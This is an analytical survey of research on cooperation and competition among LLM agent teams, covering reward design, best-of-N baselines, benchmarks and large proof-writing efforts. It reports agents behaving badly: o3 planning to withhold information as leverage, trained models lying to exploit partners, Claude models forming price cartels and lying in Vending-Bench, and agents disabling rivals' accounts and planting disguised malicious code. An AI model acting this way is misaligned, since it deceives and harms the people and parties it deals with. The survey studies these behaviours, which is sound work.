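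The second game, Overcooked, has two cooks making onion soup. In one kitchen layout, each cook can reach everything it needs. Training raised the pair's average from 0.2 to 6.8 deliveries per episode, but the agents barely worked together. One spent 69% of its choices loading onions and also handled all the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never passed each other anything.

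Mao and Perrault describe this pair as one worker and one idler. That may be slightly harsh, since one agent delivered four soups when playing alone and the other delivered two, and the waiting partner did something with its other choices. Both agents had learned to make soup by themselves, but the score would have been much the same if they had learned to work together.

In a different kitchen layout, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so they have to pass items across a counter. Neither agent could deliver soup alone, but agents trained together with the same recipe reached 7.6 deliveries. The sorting task resembles this layout.

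Waiting can also help the group, however. In the third game, Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies for good once they have eaten its last apple. Untrained agents using the menu destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400. After training, about two agents harvested while the others left the apples alone, and on average 2.5 patches survived to the end. The reward rose from about 77 apples to 98, which Mao and Perrault undersell by calling it "nearly flat", but a reader could not tell from the apple count alone that the agents had gone from destroying every patch to preserving some of them.

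Measuring only the reward would overestimate cooperation in the first kitchen and underestimate it in the orchard patches. To find out what a team has learned, researchers have to look at each agent's behaviour and ideally also test each agent alone.

### How far this applies to larger models

The number of updates depends heavily on how often the untrained model succeeds by accident, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. The sorting teams started at about 3%, which was just enough. When Mao and Perrault trained without the menu, so that the model had to choose each turn and step itself, the score stayed at zero in all three games throughout training. In Cleanup, the untrained model chose to fire its cleaning beam 95.8% of the time, usually without facing any dirt, and after training it did so 98.4% of the time.

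The figure of 200 updates partly reflects how poorly a 0.6-billion-parameter model follows instructions. Many of the early failures in the sorting task happened because the model reasoned for too long, didn't send its number or lost track of its inbox. A frontier model might follow the same prompt correctly on its first attempt, so it could need far fewer updates to learn a task this simple, or none at all.

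Harder tasks have the opposite effect. A sorted list takes seconds to produce, a program can check it perfectly, and the same routine works for every problem. But the best way to divide the work in large software projects changes from one project to the next, and it may take hours to find out whether a given division worked. If each attempt took five hours, as in Avalon-M1, the attempts behind Jha and colleagues' 200 updates would add up to 29 years of running time. A laboratory could run thousands of teams in parallel, but it would still have to pay for all of them, which would give it a strong reason to learn from fewer attempts.

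It is also unclear how general the learned habit is. The held-out sorting problems differ from the training problems only in their numbers, so 93% success shows that the agents learned the routine but does not show whether they learned when sharing is useful. The CoSIR results suggest that habits of sharing can carry over, but Jha and colleagues did not test whether agents trained on sorting would share information in another task, or would keep broadcasting private numbers to teammates who did not need them.

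## When joint training produces silence or exploitation

Agents that train together don't always learn to help one another. In the sorting task, the teams that Jha and colleagues trained with individual rewards succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 93% for teams trained with a team reward. As training went on, more of their agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing.

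A two-agent version of the task shows the incentive. Each agent holds one number and needs the other's. Each cell lists A's reward first and B's second, leaving out the small token penalty.

| | B sends | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **A stays silent** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A's reward depends entirely on what B does. Sending never helps A, and this barely counts as a social dilemma because T exceeds R only by the few tokens A saves by staying silent. With a team reward, both agents would get 1 in every cell except the bottom right, so A would gain by sending whenever B stayed silent.

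The training method overvalues silence, which may help explain why a whole team goes silent when doing so saves only a few tokens. The program compares all 32 agents that attempted the same problem. If exactly one agent in a team of four stays silent, only that agent can collect all four numbers, so only that agent can score. If it is the only success among the 32, its advantage is about +5.6, while each of the three teammates that helped it gets about −0.18. Training therefore makes silence more likely, although the agent would have succeeded just as well if it had sent its number. This effect follows from the reward rule, but Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much of the silence it explains.

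Individual rewards did not do this harm in the maze, where the teams still beat sets of four agents trained alone. Jha and colleagues point out that any agent can reach the exit by itself and that reports from teammates help it get there. This explains why agents read messages, but it is a weaker explanation of why they send them. Only the first agent to reach the exit scores, so reporting an empty branch could help a teammate win. Agents may send messages because announcing a branch keeps the others out of it. The maze agents had also begun by imitating demonstrations full of such announcements and reports, and 200 updates may not have been enough for the habit to fade.

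### When helping costs nothing

Instructions to cooperate don't reliably make up for a missing incentive. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight existing models, without further training, in a game where helping is free. Ten agents running the same model hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of the pieces it holds and submit finished tasks, all without limit or charge. A public directory lists who holds what. Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

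A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything others request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, while o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, completed only 17%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for pieces and submit tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only answered them, o3 reached 15%. About 39% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

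A bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum, while spelling out the best procedure in the prompt increased it by only 83%. GPT-5-mini gained more from the procedure, which doubled its output, than from the bonus, which increased it by 75%.

The test doesn't separate unwillingness from inability as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, so it seemed to withhold little, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when software made the requests instead. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents.

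The paper's title also claims more than its data support. The correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but with only eight models, all from 2025, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to +0.8. Greater capability did not guarantee cooperation, but the results don't show that it makes models less cooperative.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning makes models greedy

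In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in games where a player gives up some reward by cooperating. Two copies of a model played ten rounds against each other, and each copy received its own reward.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The researchers called the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. In another game, the players divided hats, books and balls whose values were public.

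In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player first privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins.

The players do best together if they reveal their hands honestly and the winner takes all the coins. Each player then averages 50 points a round. If both always claim everything and split the coins equally, they average 27.5. When a greedy player meets a cooperative one, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperative player 25. Being greedy toward a cooperative partner therefore raises a player's average by only 2.5 points while lowering the partner's by 25.

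In all three games, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up close to the greedy payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had all started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents announced their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. Sharing weights, which helped agents coordinate in the sorting task, didn't prevent any of this.

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, a commercial OpenAI model. GPT-5 nano's weights stayed fixed, so only Qwen could learn from one game to the next. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 150 updates it began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes lied about which hand beat which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the false claim. Exploitation took roughly as few updates as sharing did in the sorting task, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The cost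 of using GPT-5 nano also limited them to one training run.

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned the maximum when they played each other. But they had learned to cooperate whatever their partner did, so greedy agents easily exploited them.

### Training an agent to influence its partner

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators but can't be exploited. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions change its partner's behaviour. Earlier methods calculated the partner's learning step directly, which is impractical for a language model because the computing resources needed grow with the square of the number of parameters.

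Ordinary training weights each action by its advantage, here meaning how much better the agent did from that round on than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight = A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × P(t)

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in round t, and A₂(t) is its partner's. P(t) is the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, each multiplied by γ for every round since, so recent rounds count more. β sets the strength of the new term.

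Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last round went well for the agent, with an advantage of +1, so P is 0.9. Cooperating now would leave the agent 0.3 worse off and its partner 1 better off. The weight on cooperating is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about +0.1, so training makes cooperation more likely even though it hurts the agent. If the last round had gone badly, with an advantage of −1, the weight would be about −0.7, and training would make cooperation less likely.

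The agent thus learns to treat its partner well after good rounds and badly after bad ones. The method assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever gives it the most reward, so a partner treated this way has a reason to cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In the game with hats, books and balls, they reached about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, but a single defection could end cooperation for the rest of the game. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones. Six of eight training runs produced an agent that had learned the cooperative strategy. When the researchers froze those six agents and trained new agents against them with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agents learned to cooperate because cooperation now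 gave the highest payoff.

The experiments tested the method in a fairly easy setting. Calculating A₂ requires the partner's reward, which is available when both players are copies in the same training run but not when the partner belongs to another company. The games also had only two players, and the test with new agents left out the two failed runs.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of opponents

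Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) obtained cooperation without such a formula in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against fixed players with random strategies. A fixed player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced.

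Weis and colleagues examined the process step by step to see why cooperation emerged. A network that meets many different opponents learns to identify the kind it is facing and adapt during the game, without changing its weights. This adaptability makes it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

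Suppose an extorter in Piche and colleagues' version of the game cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, and always defects after its partner defects. The partner averages 1.8 points if it always cooperates and about 1 if it always defects, so cooperating is its best choice, even though the extorter then averages 3.8.

When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each made cooperation the better choice for the other. Both became more cooperative during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. Training in the mixed pool combines these steps, and over ten runs the networks settled on cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed players, or told each network who its opponent was, the networks no longer needed to learn to adapt and ended up defecting.

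This fits what happened to Piche and colleagues' language models, which played only against copies of themselves and became greedy. Weis and colleagues think their approach could scale up because language models already adapt to what they read. The pool may need to be very varied, though, since Piche and colleagues found that using earlier versions of the same model as opponents made no noticeable difference to ordinary training. Weis and colleagues' networks were not language models and played only one game, so their result is a reason to try mixed pools on larger models but doesn't show that they work there.

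### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The closest thing to a test on a leading commercial model is Vending-Bench, a business simulation by the company Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, buying from suppliers by email. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can message one another. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena version. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also lied about paying refunds and used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

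Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, traces some of this to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and removed the training for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception and power-seeking disappeared but price-fixing continued, though less often. In one run, the model considered whether an agreement was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* overstates the change in saying that the cartels disappeared along with the lying.

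Opus 4.8 also became a worse trader. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, it finished the single-player test with about $3,000, compared with almost $11,000 for Opus 4.7. Some of that gap may have a cause other than the missing training. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it kept losing track of earlier events. At a lower setting, the gap was smaller, with Opus 4.8 finishing at about $5,800 and Opus 4.7 at about $8,000.

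It is hard to tell how much of the change came from removing the training, because the two models may differ in other ways. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the hostile agents were learning too, so this may not have been joint training. But Anthropic could see the training data and drew the connection itself, which makes this better evidence than an outside comparison.

The improvement didn't last in later models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 had invented supplier quotes and broken 11 truces with competitors,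 while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Anthropic had said in May it was working on new training to restore business skills while keeping behaviour ethical, but it isn't clear whether these models received it.

### Which training laboratories have reason to use

Laboratories have the strongest reason to use team rewards because they want groups of agents that can finish large jobs, and the finished work is usually easier to check than each agent's part in it. This kind of training should produce cooperation within the team. It may also make agents too willing to go along with others, as OpenAI believes happened with its sub-agent training. Anderson adds that limits on text and turns push agents towards terse messages that people may find harder to monitor.

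A team score is a noisy signal in a large team, which is a reason to credit agents individually. Individual credit should do little harm on jobs like the maze, but it is likely to make agents stay silent when they hold information that only their teammates need. Anderson also expects agents to claim credit for others' work and to hide their own so that nobody can take it, though he offers this as a prediction, not an observed result. Rewarding agents for useful messages could avoid some of these problems, as the small sharing bonus did for o3.

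Competitive training is commercially useful because customers want agents that can bargain and recognise a scam. Opus 4.8's losses show what a company may give up by dropping this training, so it will probably return in some form. Agents trained this way are likely to exploit suppliers and customers, and sometimes to collude with rivals against them.

Training agents to cooperate without being exploited will become more valuable as agents from different companies start to deal with one another. Training in a mixed pool would be the easier way to try this, since it needs only ordinary reinforcement learning and varied partners. But according to Anderson, laboratories are so far publicly known to use only sub-agent training.

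Cooperation should therefore appear first, and most reliably, among agents that share a developer and a score. Their cooperation with each other is weak evidence of how they will treat outsiders. For example, a company could use team rewards to teach a model to write software and competitive rewards to teach it to negotiate. The model might then share all its information with its own copies but lie to a supplier.

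## Telling coordination apart from extra computing power

Even when agents share a developer and a score, a team's success may show only that somebody ran more agents. Suppose each agent has probability p of solving a problem by itself. If N agents never communicate, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one of four agents working independently will solve it 59% of the time, and at least one of eight will solve it 83% of the time. Researchers call this baseline best-of-N. A team of eight that solved 80% of problems would do far better than one agent, but slightly worse than eight agents working independently.

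The formula assumes that the agents' failures are unrelated. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the true success rate is usually lower and researchers have to measure it. In the maze task studied by Jha and colleagues, agents trained alone found the exit in about 39% of attempts late in training. By the formula, at least one of four such agents should succeed 86% of the time, but on held-out mazes the rate was 80%. Best-of-N also assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer. In a maze, reaching the exit is proof of success, but on a question with no answer key, one agent may be right without anyone noticing.

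A fair test gives the team and the separate agents the same amount of training and the same allowance of generated text. It includes a control team that can't communicate, to show whether the messages matter. It also counts repeated work, because agents that divide a search should duplicate less of it. The comparison with separate agents is needed for the maze, but hardly for the number-sorting task, where no agent can succeed alone.

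### A maze that one agent can solve

The maze is a tree of 391 rooms. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, with ten moves between junctions. After three junctions, the paths end in 27 final rooms, one of which is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves, but a full search can take 780, and one agent's allowance of 8,192 tokens is usually too small for that.

Jha and colleagues trained some agents in teams of four and others alone. Both used the same mazes and 512 agent attempts per update. At test time, it counted as a group success if any one of the agents trained alone reached the exit.

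| Agents | Team's lead over the same number of separate agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

Four agents that could talk succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for four separate agents. That difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference of about seven points at six agents is. At eight agents the difference disappears, because separate agents find nearly every exit anyway. Communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed, since a team of four did almost as well as six separate agents, and a team of six almost as well as eight.

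The other comparison probably overstates the value of messages. When Jha and colleagues trained teams of four without messaging, their success rate was 70%, which is 19 points lower than teams with messaging and ten points lower than agents trained alone. The silent teams had started from demonstrations in which agents relied on messages, and their members tended to go through the same door first, whereas agents trained alone spread almost evenly across all three. Part of the 19-point gap therefore probably comes from taking messages away from agents prepared to use them. The nine-point lead of teams with messaging over agents trained alone is a better estimate of what a team adds.

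The same caution applies to repeated work. The rooms explored by communicating agents overlapped nearly half as much as those explored by silent teams, but the reduction is probably smaller when compared with agents trained alone.

The agents divided the maze with two kinds of message, one claiming a branch and one reporting it empty, but they weren't very good at it. All four agents made a claim before reading any messages, so 40% of their first claims duplicated a teammate's. Some agents reported a branch empty after seeing only part of it, and in 32% of failed teams an agent had read a false report about the branch that held the exit. Messages helped most in mazes where a methodical searcher would reach the exit late. Teams that used messages did 34 points better than silent teams in those mazes, but six points worse in the easiest fifth of mazes.

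Both message types came from the worked examples that the agents first imitated, which a scripted program had generated in smaller mazes. The teams kept the program's wording throughout. After imitation alone, teams succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 82% for four separate agents. Reinforcement learning then raised the teams' success rate by about five points but did not improve the separate agents. Without demonstrations, teams reached 13.5%, slightly below the 15.1% of separate agents. In the maze, reinforcement learning therefore improved a way of coordinating that people had written, but didn't produce a new one in 200 updates.

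### When talking beats many more attempts

Larger models can gain much more from communication without any extra training. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shared folder for notes and results, and tested them on 25 puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The researchers chose this older model to leave room for improvement, because newer ones solve the games easily.

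Teams of five finished 8.0% of games, and the best of five separate agents finished 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 separate agents, which generated 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. All the team's wins came from four games, so these multiples could be quite different on another set of games.

One of those games is better evidence than the average. No agent finished it in 64 solo attempts, but teams of five finished it in 65% of their 20 attempts. If p were exactly zero, best-of-N would be zero for any N. Sixty-four failures don't prove that p is zero, but they make a p above about 4.6% unlikely, and at 4.6%, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. Even with five times the usual number of moves, a single agent's success rate on the game's levels peaked at 10%.

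The result reversed at small budgets. Separate agents led until each had generated about 400,000 tokens, and when five agents had to split the number of moves normally given to one, the team did worse than a single agent. Reading and writing notes takes effort, and it helps only if an agent has time to find something worth sharing.

Park and colleagues also report record scores on longer research tasks, but these are weaker evidence because they compare only the best run from each side. On a task that involved packing irregular shapes into a box, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 in three hours, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883 for the same total agent-hours. Two larger teams of the same model, with up to 72 hours each, reached only 0.910. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials, which shows how much a best score depends on the number of tries.

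### When a team can recognise the right answer

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 with one model given about the same computing power. o3-mini studied the team's attempts at 15 competition problems and rewrote the team's instructions, such as who checks whose calculation and in what order. The models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers kept the ten most useful sets of instructions. The team followed all ten on each new problem, and o3-mini chose among the resulting answers.

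The team averaged 66.7% across five sets of mathematics and physics problems, while its strongest member alone scored 48.8%. When that member played every role itself, with roughly the team's total budget, it scored 58.7%. Extra computing power and better instructions therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent 18-point gain, and the team accounted for the other eight points.

Most of those eight points seem to come from mixing different models. A team of three copies of o3-mini, following the same instructions, scored 56.0%, lower than one copy playing all the parts. Pappu and colleagues had tuned the instructions to the mixed team, which puts the copies at a disadvantage, but the result gives no reason to think conversation between identical models helped. On one problem that all three models in the mixed team first got wrong, o3-mini found the method but miscounted, DeepSeek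 corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

Pappu and colleagues also stress that the team beat a perfect selector, which scored 59.0% by choosing a correct answer whenever any member had given one independently. They infer that discussion produced solutions no member could reach alone. This comparison is less fair than the matched-budget one, because the selector chose among the members' individual answers while the team had ten full discussions. Based on best-of-N sampling, more independent answers should have raised the selector's score too.

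A second team, working on science, general knowledge and logic, averaged 72.8%, barely above the 72.1% of one model with the same budget. It produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of problems but often chose a wrong one. To test whether teams help more when right answers are easier to recognise, Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models pairs of written solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often they picked the right one. Across eight benchmarks, the more often they did, the more the team improved on its strongest member (rank correlation 0.90). A correlation across eight benchmarks can't establish a cause, but Park and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their teams did well where a program scored each attempt, but on a test without reliable feedback along the way, pairs of agents did no better than two separate attempts.

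### The price of splitting information

Best-of-N is the right comparison when every agent has the whole problem. When information is divided, one can also ask what would happen if a single agent had all of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, define their "tax" as

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with half each

One study compared pairs of agents with a single agent, using 11 models and 32 puzzles, such as finding a route across a map when each agent sees only part of it. A single model could solve most of the puzzles easily, so a low score for the pair suggests trouble working together. The pairs could exchange up to 50 messages, while the single agent had one attempt and one chance to revise it.

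The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. More capable models lost less, though even the best lost some of theirs. All 11 models lost the most on spatial puzzles, where agents can number a grid from different corners, and the least on puzzles that require satisfying a list of constraints.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits. Agents stated facts that neither of them had been given, didn't ask for facts they lacked, answered before combining what both knew, and accepted a partner's answer without reworking it. Adding an instruction against each habit recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss. Leaving out only the instruction to rework the answer cut the recovery to about 10%. These models had not been specifically trained to work together, so the tax reflects how well they do so by default.

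Pairing a weak model with a strong one helps, but less than replacing the weak model with a second copy of the strong one. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 out of 1, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, and one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. All of these results are for two agents, and larger teams may behave differently.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

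A team can also look efficient because it had more freedom than its competitor. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for flaws. They all had the same prompt and shared a forum, and they found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

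That is about ten finds per million tokens for the team and three for the separate agents. But the separate agents were told to search the core directories, and roughly half of the team's finds lay outside them. Counting only the core code, the team's rate falls to about five per million, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. The separate agents made only 21 finds, so the remaining difference could be partly luck. The team's rate in the core code is also an underestimate, because its 27 million tokens include those it used elsewhere.

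The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. Anthropic says that agents on the team built tools and specialised, and predicts that this kind of coordination will be the more effective approach in future. The experiment can't show whether coordination helped here, because it didn't include a group of 45 agents that could search anywhere but couldn't talk to each other. Such agents might have discovered by themselves where flaws were easier to find.

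### The largest teams of 2026

The biggest efforts of the year had no such control groups either, since the laboratories wanted proofs and weren't testing teamwork.

| | Navier–Stokes | Fermat, first proof | Fermat, second proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Agents | about 10,000 at once in the successful group | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 88 hours | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
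| Generated tokens | about 130 billion | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| What people supplied | groups, versions of the problem, summaries passed between groups | a platform that tracked every piece of the proof, occasional priorities | a lead and 999 helpers, 60 statements to prove, 47 proved lemmas, a shared database |

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the proof, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they generated.

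People and separate software did much of the organising. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem, telling some groups to find a proof and others a disproof. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem in some 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to the main problem and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

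OpenAI doesn't report how 10,000 isolated agents would have done. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one would succeed 63% of the time without any coordination. That is probably not what happened, since the successful group built on earlier results, but staff relayed most of what the groups shared with each other. The contribution of the agents' own messages is unknown.

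The Fermat proofs are better evidence of agents working together. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and Anthropic's agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The first version contains about 29,500 smaller theorems that have to fit together. Best-of-N can't explain how the agents produced this proof, because separate agents would each have had to write all of it.

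Even so, Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from a Columbia University laboratory, adds that they duplicated work. The effort succeeded after the team moved to the laboratory's platform, also called Prove2Me, which tracked which statements depended on which and so showed agents what they could usefully prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the agents working within that structure and checking one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. People sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

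Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The team finished about nine times faster than the first team, used a third of the tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

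The engineers had still done much of the planning. They chose the hierarchy and sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. More importantly, 59 of the 60 statements were milestones on the way to the theorem, so the agents began with the problem broken into large pieces. They also had 47 lemmas from the first proof and ran on a newer model. Martin doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, so the faster time can't show that the agents had become better at organising themselves.

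Neither laboratory says that it trained these models for teamwork, though OpenAI trains some of its models in groups. The agents' skill at dividing tasks, keeping notes and checking one another's work must have come from their training, but it could be the same general skill that lets a single agent manage a long project. People mostly supplied the overall plan and the channels for sharing work. In the second Fermat run, however, the lead agent decided how to split up the work between milestones, which is the clearest example among the three of agents organising a large team themselves.

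## Whether newer models coordinate better

The second Fermat team, which Martin describes, ran on a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, but the team had too many other advantages for a clean comparison. Testing successive models in the same setting is more informative.

Anthropic did this in the August 2026 study that also included the 45-agent search for software flaws. Its Sonnet models are generally less capable than its Opus models, and Opus models less capable than Mythos models. Higher numbers mark newer versions. Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Opus 4.6, one of the oldest models tested, in February, so the comparison spans only about six months.

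### Building a game together

Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Some prompts only told the agents to form teams and work together, while others listed the kinds of team to form or made one agent the chief executive. The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and steep learning curves.

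An agent in such a project submits each change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main version of the program. A pull request is hard to merge if another agent has meanwhile changed the same lines, so the share that a team merges is a rough measure of how well its agents' work fits together.

Teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. These two models merged a much smaller share in large teams than in small ones. The newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, merged most of the pull requests they opened.

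Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same code. For each of an agent's files, it took the share that other agents had written. It then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so small edits to other agents' files don't give it a high score. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

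Anthropic thinks Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. This may be too harsh, because human engineers also divide programs so that people rarely edit the same file, and dividing a program well takes coordination. A good game would have been evidence that the agents had divided the work well, but no team produced one.

The rise in merging is clearer, but neither measure follows capability exactly. Sonnet 5 had the best combination of the two measures, although Anthropic describes it, in a discussion of cybersecurity safeguards, as less capable than Opus 4.8.

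### Facts that only one agent knows

In another of the August tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts held by individual agents should have tipped the decision the other way. For the group to choose well, an agent had to realise that its own information mattered and bring it up, and the others had to give that information more weight than the apparent consensus. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

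In Anthropic's tests, groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority of their votes about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give it a majority, meaning at least three votes, 31% of the time, so the other models did at best slightly better than chance, and some did worse. Each model made 400 of these decisions, too many for luck to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest.

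One model scored far above the rest on this test, which looks more like a single jump than the scaling with intelligence that Anthropic describes.

A related test used one listening agent and four scripted "scouts", which reported on things like the speed of a route. One scout sometimes lied. The listener could identify it by its contradictions with the others, but nobody had warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Both results fit Sun and colleagues' finding that more capable models lose less performance when information is split between two agents.

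### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested three copies of one model on jobs that they couldn't all complete. Each agent had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, on a machine that all three could reach. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Every model started badly. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to disguise such a script as a system health monitor.

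With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stand down or settle the fight some other way. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents never settled the fight.

The 98% figure overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, because it measures only how episodes ended. In some episodes, agents running Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview locked their rivals out first and made peace afterwards. A more capable agent can do this sooner and more effectively.

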